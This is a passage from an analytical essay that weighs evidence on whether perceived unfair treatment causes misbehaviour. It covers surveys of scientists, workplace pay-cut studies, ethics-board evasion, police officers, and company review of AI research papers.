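Misbehavior may lead scientists to perceive injustice. For example, a postdoctoral fellow who dropped inconvenient readings might excuse herself by deciding that her department treated her unfairly when it gave her bench to a colleague. Another fellow who also lost his bench but has nothing to excuse might rate the department as fair. A scientist punished for breaking a rule might also resent the punishment and rate the department as unfair. Such excuses and resentment would link perceived injustice to misbehavior in a survey even though the misbehavior came first, so the survey would overstate the effect of injustice.

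Temperament can also inflate the association between perceived injustice and misbehavior. Two professors may receive the same raise from the same department head and disagree about whether it was fair. If the one who feels cheated has always bent the rules, a fairer raise would not change his conduct.

Fernández-del-Río, Castro and Ramos-Villagrasa (2022), in *Dark Tetrad and workplace deviance*, measured both temperament and perceived justice among 613 employees, whom students at a Spanish university had recruited from people they knew. One of the traits was Machiavellianism, a tendency to distrust and manipulate others. It had a correlation of −0.24 with procedural justice and 0.22 with behavior that harms the employer. If the trait were the only connection between the two, their correlation would be the product:

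−0.24 × 0.22 ≈ −0.05

The actual correlation was −0.19, so this trait could account for only slightly more than a quarter of it. When the team held four such traits constant, most of the link between procedural justice and harming the employer remained, but the link between procedural justice and harming colleagues was no longer clearly different from zero.

Temperament could explain more of the link among scientists, because that link is smaller. In the Dutch survey, it corresponds to a coefficient of only about 0.05, and a trait like Machiavellianism could produce all of it.

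In other workplaces, Colquitt and colleagues found that negative feelings helped explain why injustice goes with counterproductive behavior, while trust in the employer and commitment to it did not. Unfair treatment may have made these employees angry, but temperament could also explain the finding, because people who were already angry for other reasons would show the same pattern.

Temperament and unfair treatment can also work together. *The impact of negatively reciprocal inclinations on worker behavior* compared two groups of male public employees in the Netherlands. Men born in 1950 lost substantial pension rights in a 2006 reform, while slightly older men kept theirs. Among men inclined to retaliate, those who lost pension rights were less motivated at work. Temperament alone cannot explain this difference, because the older group included men with the same inclination. However, the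 study measured motivation, and unmotivated employees do not necessarily break rules.

Pressure could also lead scientists to report both injustice and misbehavior, as with the professor described earlier who must win grants to keep her position. A more respectful dean might improve her opinion of the university, but she would still cut corners. In UPI's *Scientific misbehavior may be commonplace* (2006), De Vries blamed competition for much everyday misbehavior but also called for fairer organizations. Leaving pressure out of a model inflates the link between injustice and misbehavior. The Dutch team included pressure and still found a small association, so it cannot be the whole explanation unless the team measured it poorly.

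Fair employers may also attract people who behave better. A study of several large convenience-store chains, described in *strategy+business*, found that more cash and inventory went missing where employees earned less than others doing the same job nearby. Higher pay may discourage theft, but Brightmine's *Higher Wages Could Mean Lower Employee Theft, Study Says* reports that the researchers also suggested that better-paying stores attract more honest staff. A department known for fairness could likewise attract more careful scientists. This would inflate the link between perceived injustice and misbehavior, because fairness would have changed who worked in the department and not how anyone behaved.

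When one questionnaire measures both perceived injustice and misbehavior, a passing mood can also affect both sets of answers. A biologist who fills it in on the afternoon a journal rejects her paper may judge her dean and her own record keeping more harshly than she would a week later. If passing moods accounted for 5% of the variation in each set of answers, they would strengthen the correlation between the two sets by about 0.05.

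Fernández-del-Río's team checked for this kind of bias by testing whether a single factor could explain most of the variation in all the answers. It explained about 20%, and the team concluded that there was no problem because this was below the usual threshold of 50%. That threshold is too lenient, because a shared influence behind 20% of the variation in each of two measures could produce a correlation of 0.20 between them, larger than any link with justice that the team found. Skarlicki and Folger's factory study avoided the problem because coworkers reported the retaliation, while employees rated their own treatment.

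Nonresponse can inflate the link, as in the earlier invented example, or hide it. Suppose a supervisor twice takes authorship from a student, and the student falsifies a result in anger and then leaves science. A survey of working scientists would miss her, although her case would be evidence that injustice leads to misbehavior.

### How honest are the admissions?

People tend to understate conduct that others disapprove of when asked about it directly, and the wording of the question may matter. *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* pooled the answers to seven survey questions and estimated that 1.97% of scientists admitted to fabricating, falsifying or altering data or results. The estimate fell to 1.06% for questions that used the word "fabrication" or "falsification". Some scientists may admit to altering a result but not call it falsification. However, the 95% confidence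 intervals overlap widely (0.86% to 4.45% and 0.31% to 3.51%), so the difference could be due to chance.

If all scientists are equally likely to deny misbehavior, denial doesn't create a link between perceived injustice and reported misbehavior. But resentful scientists may be more or less honest than others, which could distort the link. The two invented examples in the table give identical survey results.

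| Invented example | Group | Have misbehaved | Share of these who admit it | Admit it in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injustice affects conduct | Feel unfairly treated | 40% | One half | 20% |
| | Feel fairly treated | 30% | One half | 15% |
| Injustice affects candor | Feel unfairly treated | 30% | Two-thirds | 20% |
| | Feel fairly treated | 30% | One half | 15% |

The survey's odds ratio would be about 1.4 in both cases. If injustice affects conduct, the true ratio is about 1.6, and the survey slightly understates it because scientists who misbehave are equally likely to deny it whether or not they feel unfairly treated. If injustice affects only scientists' willingness to admit misbehavior, the true ratio is 1 and the apparent link is false. The survey's ratio would instead be too low if resentful scientists distrusted the promise of anonymity and confessed less.

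*Testing for Questionable Research Practices in a Meta-Analysis* describes a survey of US psychologists in which Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec rewarded candor. Each respondent reported whether they had used a questionable practice and estimated how others would answer. A formula used both answers to score the respondent's truthfulness, and a higher score meant a larger donation to a charity of their choice. John's team found that the incentive increased admissions, especially of the practices that respondents considered hardest to defend. This suggests that ordinary anonymous surveys, such as the one Martinson's team ran in 2002, miss more of the serious misbehavior than of the minor kind.

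The Dutch team used the randomized response method to ask about fabrication and falsification. The method works only if respondents understand and follow the instructions. *More is not always better* raises doubts about whether they do either, and notes that respondents' sense of privacy under such methods has been far from satisfactory.

Small mistakes matter a great deal when the behavior is rare. In the earlier die-rolling example, 20% of people said yes, which gave an estimate of 5%. But suppose that nobody has misbehaved, and that one person in 20 says yes by mistake when the die calls for a truthful answer. The share who say yes would again be 20%:

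1/6 + (2/3 × 0.05) = 0.20

Researchers would then report 5% misconduct among people who had committed none. Excessive caution lowers the estimate instead. If 5% have misbehaved but one person in ten says no whatever the die shows, the share of yes answers falls to 18% and the estimate to 2%. The gap between the 8.3% in the Dutch survey and the 0.3% in the 2002 survey therefore does not reliably measure how many scientists lie when asked directly.

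Readers can misinterpret even truthful admissions. The psychologists Klaus Fiedler and Norbert Schwarz criticized readers of John's survey for confusing the share of people who had ever used a practice with how often they used it. If 40% of researchers have ever left out a measurement, each of them does so in one study out of ten, and all researchers run the same number of studies, the practice affects only 4% of studies. *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?*, a survey covering several countries, found that involvement in questionable practices was widespread but not systematic.

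A yes-or-no question about misbehavior can also distort its apparent link with injustice. If 30% of both resentful and contented scientists have ever kept poor records, the question would show no link, even if the resentful ones did it every week. It could also show a misleading link, because resentful scientists may run more projects and so have more chances to have done it once. The Dutch team's scale from "never" to "always" handles the first problem better than the 2002 survey's yes-or-no questions.

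### Theft after a pay cut

Studies of other workplaces can avoid some of these problems by recording what happens after an employer changes how it treats people. *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (Greenberg, 1990) is the best-known. A manufacturer in the US Midwest had lost two large contracts and decided to cut pay by 15% for ten weeks at two of its three plants instead of laying anyone off. Greenberg helped the company plan two different announcements of the cut, and each of the two plants was randomly assigned one of them.

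At Plant A, the company president spent about 90 minutes explaining the pay cut. He showed charts of the company's finances, said he regretted the decision and that everyone at the plant would share the loss, and answered questions for an hour. At Plant B, a vice president spoke for about 15 minutes, gave little explanation beyond the lost contracts, and offered to answer one or two questions before leaving to catch a plane. Plant C had no pay cut because the lost contracts did not affect it.

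Staff from headquarters, who did not know what Greenberg expected to find, counted each plant's inventory every week. Greenberg measured theft as the percentage of tools, supplies and other stock that they could not account for. Employees also rated the fairness of their pay on a scale from 20 to 90.

| | Plant A: full explanation | Plant B: brief explanation | Plant C: no cut |
|---|---|---|---|
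| Theft rate during the cut | 5.7% | 8.9% | 3.7% |
| Pay fairness before the cut | 61.2 | 56.9 | 61.3 |
| Pay fairness during the cut | 59.6 | 40.2 | 61.0 |
| Resignations during the cut | 1 | 12 | 0 |

Theft rates at the three plants did not differ significantly before the pay cut or after it ended. During the cut, the theft rate at Plant B was more than twice that at Plant C, and nearly a quarter of Plant B's employees resigned. Because employees at both plants lost the same share of pay, the 3.2-percentage-point difference in theft rates cannot come from the size of the cut. It fits the idea that an honest, respectful explanation reduces retaliation.

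Theft also rose at Plant A, where employees considered their pay about as fair as before. Some of them may have stolen because they needed the money. If so, comparing Plant B with Plant C overstates the effect of perceived injustice, and comparing Plant B with Plant A gives a better estimate.

The main weakness is that each condition had only one plant, so random assignment could not balance out differences between the plants. Greenberg acknowledged that employees at one plant might have had stronger norms against stealing, or more faith that the cut would be temporary. The announcements also differed in several ways, including the speaker's rank, so nobody can tell whether the information, the apology or the president's presence was responsible for the effect. The company had the recordings of the meetings destroyed, so other researchers cannot examine them.

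The paper's degrees of freedom, which reflect how much data a test uses, also look wrong for two of the three plants. Each plant had ten weekly theft figures for each of three periods, or 30 in all, which should give 27 degrees of freedom. Greenberg reports 27 for Plant B but 52 for Plant A and 55 for Plant C. These figures equal the number of employees with complete questionnaires at each plant minus three, yet he had no theft figures for individual employees. This may be a reporting error, but it makes the evidence for a rise in theft at Plant A less certain. The Los Angeles Times' *Retaliation Seen as Impetus for Theft Among Workers* reports a smaller rise at Plant A, from 3% to 4%, and a rise from 3% to 8% at Plant B.

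Greenberg also could not determine why people stole. They may have wanted to make up for lost pay, or simply to hurt the company. He cites earlier research on dock workers who regarded theft as "an entitlement due from exploiting employers". This belief may have led to the theft or resulted from it.

### Later studies of pay cuts

In *Counterproductive Worker Behavior After a Pay Cut*, Coviello, Deserranno and Persico (2020) used individual worker records to study a US retailer's call center. In mid-2014, the retailer unexpectedly raised the sales targets that determined its sales representatives' commissions, because its stores were in financial trouble. If the representatives' performance had stayed the same, their commission earnings would have fallen by 13%. Customer representatives at the same center earned a fixed wage that did not change, so they served as a comparison group.

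Resignations by sales representatives and refunds to their customers jumped within two weeks and stayed high for the 14 weeks the researchers tracked. The representatives took as many calls and sold as much as before, but customers returned more of what they bought. The retailer believed some representatives were deliberately selling people the wrong items. Coviello and colleagues present evidence for this but say they cannot prove the motive.

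The need for money is a poor explanation here, because refunds reduced the representatives' own commission. Their earnings fell by 28%, of which the researchers attribute 13 percentage points to the new targets and 15 to the additional refunds. A resentful temperament is also unlikely to explain the jump, because the study compared the same workers before and after the change, though temperament may explain who reacted most. However, the study covered only one company, and the researchers did not ask workers how fair they thought the change was. The study supports Greenberg's conclusion that a pay cut can lead to harmful behavior, but it did not test whether a better explanation of the pay cut would have helped.

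Other studies of pay changes mostly measured effort, and their results were mixed. *A Pay Change and Its Long-term Consequences* reports that output and effort fell by 30% and absences rose after a professional services firm unexpectedly raised its consultants' fixed wages and reduced their bonuses. Some of the decline may be a normal response to smaller bonuses, although the decline came from consultants who expected to lose from the change. Coviello and colleagues cite one experiment in which library workers put in less effort after an unexpected wage cut and another in which people stuffing envelopes did not.

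Theft is also associated with grievances other than pay. *Correlates of Employee Theft*, a survey of employees at 18 fast-food restaurants, found that procedural justice predicted how much theft employees had observed, while distributive and interactional justice did not. But the survey measured perceptions and had no pay change to compare, so it has most of the same problems as the surveys of scientists.

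### Laboratory experiments

In the laboratory, researchers can randomly assign people to fair or unfair treatment, which rules out temperament, outside pressure and earlier misbehavior as explanations for a difference between groups. Greenberg followed his factory study with *Stealing in the Name of Justice* (1993), an experiment in which students earned money for a task. According to 1cademy's *Greenberg's (1993) Study on Procedural Justice and Employee Theft*, students were more likely to take more money than they were due if they had received a curt explanation of their pay instead of a thorough one.

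Grosch and Rau (2020), in *Procedural Unfair Wage Differentials and Their Effects on Unethical Behavior*, separated an unfair procedure from an unfair outcome. Participants spent eight minutes counting zeros in grids of numbers. In every version of the experiment, half of them earned nothing, a quarter earned €5 and a quarter earned €15. Only the method of deciding who earned what changed:

| Version | How the researchers allocated pay |
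|---|---|
| Competition | Everyone competed, and the best performers earned the most |
| Random | A lottery gave everyone an equal chance |
| Discrimination | A lottery excluded half from any pay, and the rest competed |

Each person who had earned nothing was then paired with an anonymous partner who had been paid. Each had six €1 canteen vouchers, and either could destroy any number of the other's. Destroying vouchers cost the person who did it nothing and earned them nothing. Half the time the computer destroyed a random number instead, so a participant could pass off a spiteful choice as chance.

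Unpaid participants destroyed significantly more vouchers in the discrimination version than in the other two. They earned nothing in all three versions, so the procedure must have caused the difference. Their victims had not chosen the procedure, just as the people harmed by a resentful scientist's careless records usually had no part in causing her grievance.

But the experiment allowed participants to destroy vouchers, so nobody had to break a rule. Grosch and Rau cite experiments on cheating (Gill, Prowse and Vlassopoulos, 2013) and lying (Banerjee, Gupta and Villeval, 2018) as evidence that people may also respond to unfair procedures with dishonesty. These experiments make it hard to argue that injustice never causes bad behavior. They provide much less evidence about the size of the effect among scientists, who could lose their careers and usually have months to calm down rather than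 minutes.

### How strong is the link in other workplaces?

Meta-analyses pool many studies, so they give a better idea of the usual size of the association. These meta-analyses looked at counterproductive work behavior, which is deliberate harm to an organization or its people, such as stealing, sabotaging equipment or abusing colleagues. A 2001 meta-analysis by Cohen-Charash and Spector, which Fernández-del-Río and colleagues quote, found that this behavior had average correlations of −0.22 with procedural justice and −0.28 with distributive justice. The larger review by Colquitt and colleagues found almost no difference between the two correlations.

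| Type of justice | Samples | Average correlation (95% confidence interval) | Corrected for measurement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | 30 | −0.23 (−0.28 to −0.18) | −0.28 |
| Distributive | 24 | −0.22 (−0.27 to −0.18) | −0.26 |
| Interpersonal | 10 | −0.20 (−0.27 to −0.13) | −0.24 |
| Informational | 9 | −0.23 (−0.30 to −0.17) | −0.29 |

Random error in the questionnaires weakens correlations, and the corrected figures estimate what the correlations would be without it. The correction does not remove bias from respondents' moods, candor or temperament, so a corrected figure may be further from the causal effect than the original.

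Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that one measure explains in the other. For procedural justice, this is 0.23 × 0.23, or about 5%. For distributive justice, the older figure of −0.28 gives about 8%. These shares are small, but they can still mean noticeable differences in behavior. If half of all employees felt fairly treated and half of all employees misbehaved, a correlation of −0.23 would mean that about 62% of those who felt unfairly treated misbehaved, compared with 38% of the others.

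The association also varies widely between workplaces. Colquitt and colleagues estimated that 80% of the corrected correlations with procedural justice lie between −0.47 and −0.09. An average for factories, shops and offices is therefore a poor prediction for a university department.

### How much of the link among scientists could be causal?

The Dutch survey gives a low estimate, a coefficient of 0.05, which explains about 0.25% of the variance in misbehavior, one-twentieth of the share explained in other workplaces. If the whole association were causal, making academics feel one standard deviation more fairly treated would reduce the share who frequently engage in a questionable practice by about two percentage points. If half of the association came from temperament, candor or mood, the reduction would be about one point.

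If the correlation of −0.23 from the workplace meta-analyses applied to scientists and were entirely causal, the same improvement in fairness would reduce the share from 51% to very roughly 41%. This reduction is probably too large, since many of the studies behind the correlation also relied on employees' own reports and did not control for other causes. The Dutch estimate may be too small, because the model held publication pressure constant.

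A small causal effect is more likely than none, because studies with comparison groups have found that pay cuts and unfair procedures led people to do harm. But the effect probably explains no more than a few percent of the variation in everyday misbehavior among scientists. The survey evidence on fabrication and falsification is too imprecise for even a rough estimate.

A university could test whether perceived injustice causes misbehavior by introducing an appeals process for laboratory space in a random half of its departments, then having outside auditors check record keeping in all of them a year later. The audits would not rely on scientists to report their own misbehavior honestly, and random selection would keep differences in temperament and pressure from biasing the comparison. However, if the effect is as small as the Dutch survey suggests, even 40 departments would be far too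 few to detect it.

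## Do people evade oversight that they consider unfair?

Unfair treatment could make scientists keep careless records without making any of them evade a reviewer. The closest parallel to hazard review outside AI is the institutional review board (IRB), which can stop a study of human subjects before it begins. Two psychologists argued in 2005 that unfair IRBs encourage researchers to deceive them, but most of their evidence was anecdotal. Surveys of police officers have better statistics, but they measure a kind of disobedience that is less like evading a review.

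### The argument that unfair boards encourage deceit

In *The IRB paradox* (2005), Patricia Keith-Spiegel and Gerald Koocher argued that overzealous review boards may leave some investigators feeling unjustly treated. Those investigators may then deceive the board, which will rarely find out. The paradox is that a board that tries harder to protect human subjects may protect them less, because it no longer knows what some researchers are doing.

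NIH funded the work behind this argument. The project summary in Grantome described a link between IRB problems and misconduct as probable but not yet systematically explored. It predicted that researchers who consider an IRB unfair would comply less with its rulings and commit more misconduct. The team planned a large survey of what researchers want from an IRB, a vignette study, and a pilot project to collect incidents. None of these would show whether researchers who felt unfairly treated deceived their boards more often than others did.

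In the published incidents, some investigators evaded the board by collecting data before it had approved the study, some never submitted the study, and some misdescribed it. *Fairness and common sense can ease tensions* (2006), an interview with Koocher, describes an investigator whose protocol had failed two appeals. He submitted a paper with contrived data and reported that his procedures conformed to the board's requirements. If this account is accurate, he both evaded the board and fabricated data, as strain theory would predict of someone who still needed a publication.

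Koocher and Keith-Spiegel mailed more than 1,000 anonymous questionnaires, and Koocher recalled that 400 to 600 people replied. The stories of deceit came from respondents who offered narratives, some of them by telephone, and the paper printed them as adapted scenarios. The interview's subheading, "PIs admit to deceit when IRBs are thought unjust", makes these stories sound like a survey result, but the interview does not say how many people described deceit (PIs are principal investigators, who lead research projects). Researchers with a grievance were probably also the most eager to tell a story.

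These stories also rely on the evader's own explanation, which may be an excuse of the kind that neutralization theory describes.

Keith-Spiegel described two further studies in another interview, *Over regulating can put subjects at risk* (2006). One was a national survey of what federally funded investigators wanted from their IRBs, in which qualities related to fairness ranked first and protecting research participants ranked seventh. Investigators evidently care how boards treat them, but the survey did not cover what they would do if a board treated them badly. They may also have considered every item on the list important, so the ranking does not show that they cared little about participants.

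The vignette study came closer to testing the argument. Researchers read about an investigator who committed some form of scientific misconduct after his IRB turned him down. How fairly the board treated him varied between versions. Readers who thought it had treated him unfairly were much more sympathetic to him but still disagreed with what he did. The team had predicted that unfair treatment would also make the misconduct seem less serious, but Keith-Spiegel mentioned only the increased sympathy.

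Sympathy might still make evasion easier. Someone who feels sorry for the investigator may not report him, or may later excuse the same conduct in herself. But continued disapproval should discourage most people from doing the same. In Gordon and Harton's survey, biologists who considered it more wrong to change a study without IRB approval said they were less likely to do it.

### Strict boards and unfair boards

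The paradox holds only if strictness drives enough researchers to evade review. Suppose that 100 planned studies would each harm someone unless a board intervened. A strict board prevents the harm in 80% of the studies it sees, and a lenient board does so in 70%. If every researcher submits to the lenient board, it prevents harm in 70 studies. The strict board would need to see 87.5 studies to do as well:

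0.80 × 87.5 = 70

In this invented example, strictness makes people less safe only if it causes more than one in eight researchers to evade review. The anecdotes give no rate to compare with that figure.

A board can also be strict without being unfair. Keith-Spiegel advised boards to publish their procedures, watch for their own biases, treat researchers with respect, explain rejections in writing, and let rejected researchers address the board. One of her colleagues had an IRB that sent rejections as a form letter with an X in a box marked "Disapproved". Her remedies would change how that board delivers its decision without requiring it to approve a study it considers unsafe. She thought respect mattered most for keeping angry researchers from trying to get around a board, but she was judging from experience, since no study had compared the remedies.

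Koocher gave an example of a disagreement with an IRB that ended without deceit. He had proposed asking seriously ill adolescents whether they worried about dying, and a physician on the board objected that nobody should ask children such a question. Koocher's team replied that researchers elsewhere had used the same questionnaire with hundreds of children and reported no ill effects. The board was willing to correct its mistake and let the study go ahead, so he had no need to evade it. He also criticized boards that decide by consensus, since one outspoken member can block an otherwise acceptable study.

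Some of the pressure to deceive an IRB has little to do with fairness. An IRB administrator told Koocher that she felt sorry for investigators who support dozens of people in a large laboratory and fear having to lay them off if funding stops. Such an investigator would still have those salaries to pay even if the board rejected a study courteously and explained its reasons well.

The type of research may matter too. Keith-Spiegel heard mostly about social and behavioral researchers, partly because she was one herself. She expected the more extreme forms of evasion to be less likely in biomedical research, where the risk to subjects and the chance of being caught may be greater. If she was right, how often researchers evade review of interviews and classroom studies is a poor guide to how often they would evade review of dangerous work.

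### How many researchers avoid ethics review?

Nearly 8% of the scientists in the 2002 survey admitted to circumventing minor human-subject requirements, but the survey's questions about fair procedures concerned resources, not IRBs. The later faculty survey covered regulatory bodies, but its abstract reports no separate result for evading them.

In *Ethnographers' Experiences of Institutional Ethics Oversight*, Wynn (2011) asked ethnographers about their compliance with ethics oversight and its fairness. Ethnographers study communities largely by observing and talking to people over long periods, and many complain that ethics committees apply rules designed for medical trials. One committee, for example, asked an ethnographer for a list of interview questions before a year of fieldwork. Wynn received 315 responses, mostly from anthropologists in the United States, Canada, Australia, Britain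 and New Zealand. Of the respondents, 59% said they always sought ethics approval, 17% usually did, 6% sometimes did, 6% rarely did, and 13% never did.

Some people in the last three groups were not evading review. About 5% of respondents came from universities that had no ethics review, and others had done fieldwork before such review became normal. Wynn went to Egypt for her doctoral research without seeking IRB approval because, as far as she knew, students in her department did not seek it at the time, though she later felt furtive about it.

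The reasons respondents gave are a better guide to deliberate avoidance.

| Reason for seeking or not seeking approval | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Seek it because a university, funder, country or other organization requires it | 172 |
| Seek it because it is useful, important, ethical or standard practice | 47 |
| Seek it to protect themselves | 9 |
| Seek it specifically to protect the people they study | 5 |
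| Do not seek it because it is too daunting, tedious, inconvenient or unreasonable | 12 |
| Do not seek it because it would not make their research more ethical | 11 |

At most 23 people, or about 8% of those who answered, gave a reason that suggests deliberate avoidance. Some of them may have worked where nobody required approval. Only the word "unreasonable" comes close to a complaint about fairness, and Wynn grouped it with inconvenience.

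Forty-eight percent of respondents agreed that committees treat researchers fairly, 37% were neutral, and at most 15% disagreed. Wynn did not report whether those who disagreed were less likely to seek approval. She found that senior researchers, who had earned their highest degrees in the 1970s or 1980s, were just as likely to seek approval as the most recent graduates.

Many respondents complied with committees whose decisions they disliked. About a fifth had been asked for major changes to their most recently reviewed project. Of these, 52% thought the changes harmed the quality of the research, and 32% thought they harmed the welfare of the people studied. Only 8% thought the changes protected those people. One researcher in Canada said they complied anyway because the committee was trying to protect people, the grants office would not release money without the committee's approval, and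 the university would probably fire anyone it caught doing research without it.

That answer suggests that enforcement can keep researchers compliant when they doubt the review. A low rate of evasion is therefore weak evidence that people accept a committee's authority. If the grants office stopped checking for approval, researchers who trusted the committee might still seek it, but those who had complied only to get the money might stop.

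Respondents also found ways to influence committees without deceiving them. Many tried to get an anthropologist appointed to their local committee, and some who served on one came to value review more. The most disillusioned were often people who had never served on a committee, did not understand how it worked, and saw no way to influence or appeal its decisions. Wynn suggests that stories about committees also lead ethnographers to censor themselves in their applications, and sometimes to change their projects. Dropping a sensitive question from a study is not evasion, though science may lose something useful as a result.

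Those stories can spread a sense of injustice beyond the people a committee has treated badly, and the committee may lose the trust of researchers who have never submitted anything to it. Only a minority of respondents reported a horror story of their own, but many who had never had a really bad experience told one about a colleague. The sample may exaggerate this discontent, because Wynn recruited through mailing lists and acquaintances, and people with memorable experiences of ethics review had more reason to respond.

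### Fear of complaining

A researcher who cannot safely object has fewer alternatives to evasion. In *Principal Investigator Views of the IRB System*, Whitney, Alcser and colleagues (2008) emailed NIH-funded investigators open-ended questions about their institutional review boards (IRBs). Two of the 28 who replied mentioned fear of IRBs unprompted. One wrote that frustrated investigators "dare not speak out" in case committees delay their studies indefinitely, and that letters to IRBs were full of pleading. The other wondered whether an email survey was wise, since the institution might be monitoring email.

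A researcher who fears that the board will punish her for complaining may hide her next study from it. Or she may do whatever it asks, because she expects a worse punishment if it catches her hiding something. Whitney and colleagues did not ask about evasion, so their survey cannot show which response is more common. Only 14% of the people they contacted replied, and they cautioned against drawing any numerical conclusions from the answers.

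The survey does show that researchers can criticize IRBs without opposing the purpose of review. Every respondent recognized, at least implicitly, the importance of treating human subjects properly. About 40% had served on an IRB, including two whose comments were entirely negative. A quarter said that protecting subjects did not seem to be IRBs' highest priority, and several thought boards were protecting themselves or their institutions instead. A researcher with that view might evade the board and still take care not to harm her subjects. But she might also misjudge the danger, and that possibility is the main reason for having someone else review the study.

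### Unclear and inconsistent rules

Researchers who complain that IRBs are arbitrary may sometimes be right. *More Than Cheating* (Spellecy and May, 2012) cites a review of 43 published studies that found US boards differ in how they apply federal regulations, how long they take, and what they decide. Two boards may assess the same protocol and disagree about its risks or whether to approve it. Such differences fail to meet Leventhal's criterion of consistency.

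Spellecy and May argue that widespread noncompliance may reveal a problem with the legitimacy of the IRB system as well as with researchers' honesty. They draw on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to argue that people cannot follow contradictory or unexplained rules, which is hard to dispute. They also make the more controversial argument that a system of rules may lose its legitimacy if the people subject to it do not accept it, and that noncompliance is a sign that they do not.

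Unclear rules explain mistakes better than they explain evasion. A researcher who skips review because she wrongly believes her study is exempt isn't trying to avoid oversight, and a clearer form would solve the problem. Rejecting the review board's authority could explain deliberate evasion, but noncompliance alone doesn't establish this, because people also break rules they accept when obeying is burdensome or nobody is checking. To show that researchers evade the board because they see it as illegitimate, a study would have to measure what they think of it separately from whether they obey it.

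Spellecy and May cite the survey in Martinson's 2005 commentary as evidence of widespread cheating, but most of the behaviors in that survey had nothing to do with IRBs. Spellecy and May want IRBs to presume that an application is adequate and ask for changes only when there is a demonstrated need, instead of rewriting consent forms to suit their own preferences. They do not claim that an unfair system justifies cheating.

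They also discuss "IRB shopping", in which researchers submit a protocol to several boards until one approves it. The Food and Drug Administration considered banning the practice and decided not to. IRB shopping shows how difficult it can be to define evasion. A researcher who tells each board the truth has not misled anyone, and a second board may correct an unreasonable decision by the first. But if boards disagree about a study's risks, trying enough of them will favor the one that sees the least danger. Suppose that each board has a 20% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous study, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of three boards approves it is then almost half:

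1 − 0.8³ = 0.49

To offer appeals without creating this problem, an organization could show the second reviewer the first decision and the reasons for it.

### Police officers

Police officers work under detailed rules but often without a supervisor present, so they have many chances to disregard the rules. Reynolds and Helfers (2019), in *Organizational Injustice and Police Misconduct*, surveyed members of a police association in a southern US state. Of about 6,000 officers contacted, 1,861 responded (31%), and the analysis covered 1,080 who were not supervisors. Officers answered six questions about whether evaluations, discipline, career opportunities and general treatment were fair. Each answer was scored from 1 to 6, so totals could range from 6 to 36, and the average was 22.4.

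The officers also reported, from 1 (never) to 6 (most of the time), how often they used rules, policies or laws against the administration (average 2.83), purposely undermined its goals (1.39) and purposely disregarded its policies (1.50). The table compares officers who differ by six points on the fairness scale, or one step on every question. It shows how many times higher the odds of choosing each answer over "never" are for the officer who sees less fairness. The table's figures are calculated from the published results.

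| Answer, compared with "never" | Uses rules against the administration | Undermines its goals | Disregards its policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely | No clear link | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Seldom | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Sometimes | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Often | 2.2 | 7.8 | 3.3 |
| Most of the time | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

The last figure for disregarding policies corrects an apparent misprint in the paper, which gives an odds ratio of 1.88 for each extra point of fairness. That ratio would mean that fairness makes people more likely to disregard policies, but the coefficient beside it is −0.15, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.86.

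Reynolds and Helfers concluded that fairness matters but that the resulting behavior is "not substantial", because most of their odds ratios were only a little below 1. However, each ratio is for a one-point difference on a scale with a 30-point range, so officers far apart on the scale can differ greatly. Frequent defiance is still rare. If three officers often disregard policies for every 100 who never do, an odds ratio of 3.3 would raise the three to about ten.

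Disregarding policies is the closest of the three to evading a review, but the paper's examples include accepting free coffee and running errands on duty. Officers can also use rules against the administration by obeying them to excess. If a department requires officers to call a supervisor whenever a member of the public asks for one, a resentful officer can offer to call one for everyone he meets, keeping the supervisor driving from call to call. A researcher could similarly overwhelm a review board with trivial questions while hiding nothing from it.

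As in the surveys of scientists, it is uncertain whether the perceived unfairness or the misbehavior came first, especially because two of the six fairness questions were about discipline, which officers who disregard policies are more likely to have faced. Wolfe and Piquero's 2011 study, which Reynolds and Helfers cite, used citizen complaints, internal investigations and disciplinary charges instead of asking officers about acts of defiance. Officers who felt more fairly treated had fewer of all three. But being investigated can make an officer feel unfairly treated, and these records leave out any evasion that nobody noticed.

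Police Chief Magazine's *Organizational Justice Affects Officer Attitudes toward Misconduct* describes a much larger survey, which covered just under 16,000 officers in 101 agencies and compared two methods of controlling misconduct. Its finding about justice concerns attitudes, as its title indicates. An officer may come to see misconduct as less serious without committing any, just as readers of Keith-Spiegel's vignette sympathized with the investigator without approving of what he did.

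In an earlier interview study, Reynolds and two colleagues asked officers how they had responded to unfair treatment. Some did less police work on their own initiative, and some took precautions against complaints and punishment. The least common response was deliberately trying to undermine the department or embarrass its leaders. The officers who took precautions mainly wanted to avoid sanctions, so their departments may have gained more careful compliance without better police work.

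## How do AI researchers respond to hazard review?

Ethics boards and police departments are only rough parallels to hazard review of AI research. AI companies review their employees' papers before publication, and since 2020 some of these reviews have led to open disputes. But in most of the publicized cases, reviewers seem to have been more concerned about the company's secrets or reputation than about dangerous knowledge. Staff mostly responded by objecting or resigning. Better evidence on review for possible harm comes from a Stanford grant program and a machine-learning conference, where researchers generally cooperated, though some put in very little effort.

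### What company reviewers look for

Google's process is the best documented. The company already checked its researchers' papers for problems such as disclosure of trade secrets, and in 2020 it added a "sensitive topics" review. Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020) reprints a Reuters investigation by Dave and Dastin. They report that Google, on internal webpages, asked researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing topics such as face analysis and the classification of people by race, gender or political affiliation. They quote a warning on one page that seemingly inoffensive projects could raise "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues".

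Employees may judge a reviewer's decision to block a paper very differently depending on the reason. The reviewer may be worried about a hazard, such as an explanation of how to defeat a security system, or may be protecting the company from a paper that makes a product look bad. In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. A senior manager also told researchers who wrote a study on content recommendation to "take great care to strike a positive tone".

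At Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, the concern reported in 2025 was mostly commercial. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) cites a Financial Times report in which seven current and former scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026) adds that some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI faced a six-month embargo to keep competitors from benefiting. Work that could expose weaknesses in the company's products also became harder to publish. DeepMind said at the time that it remained committed to publishing research.

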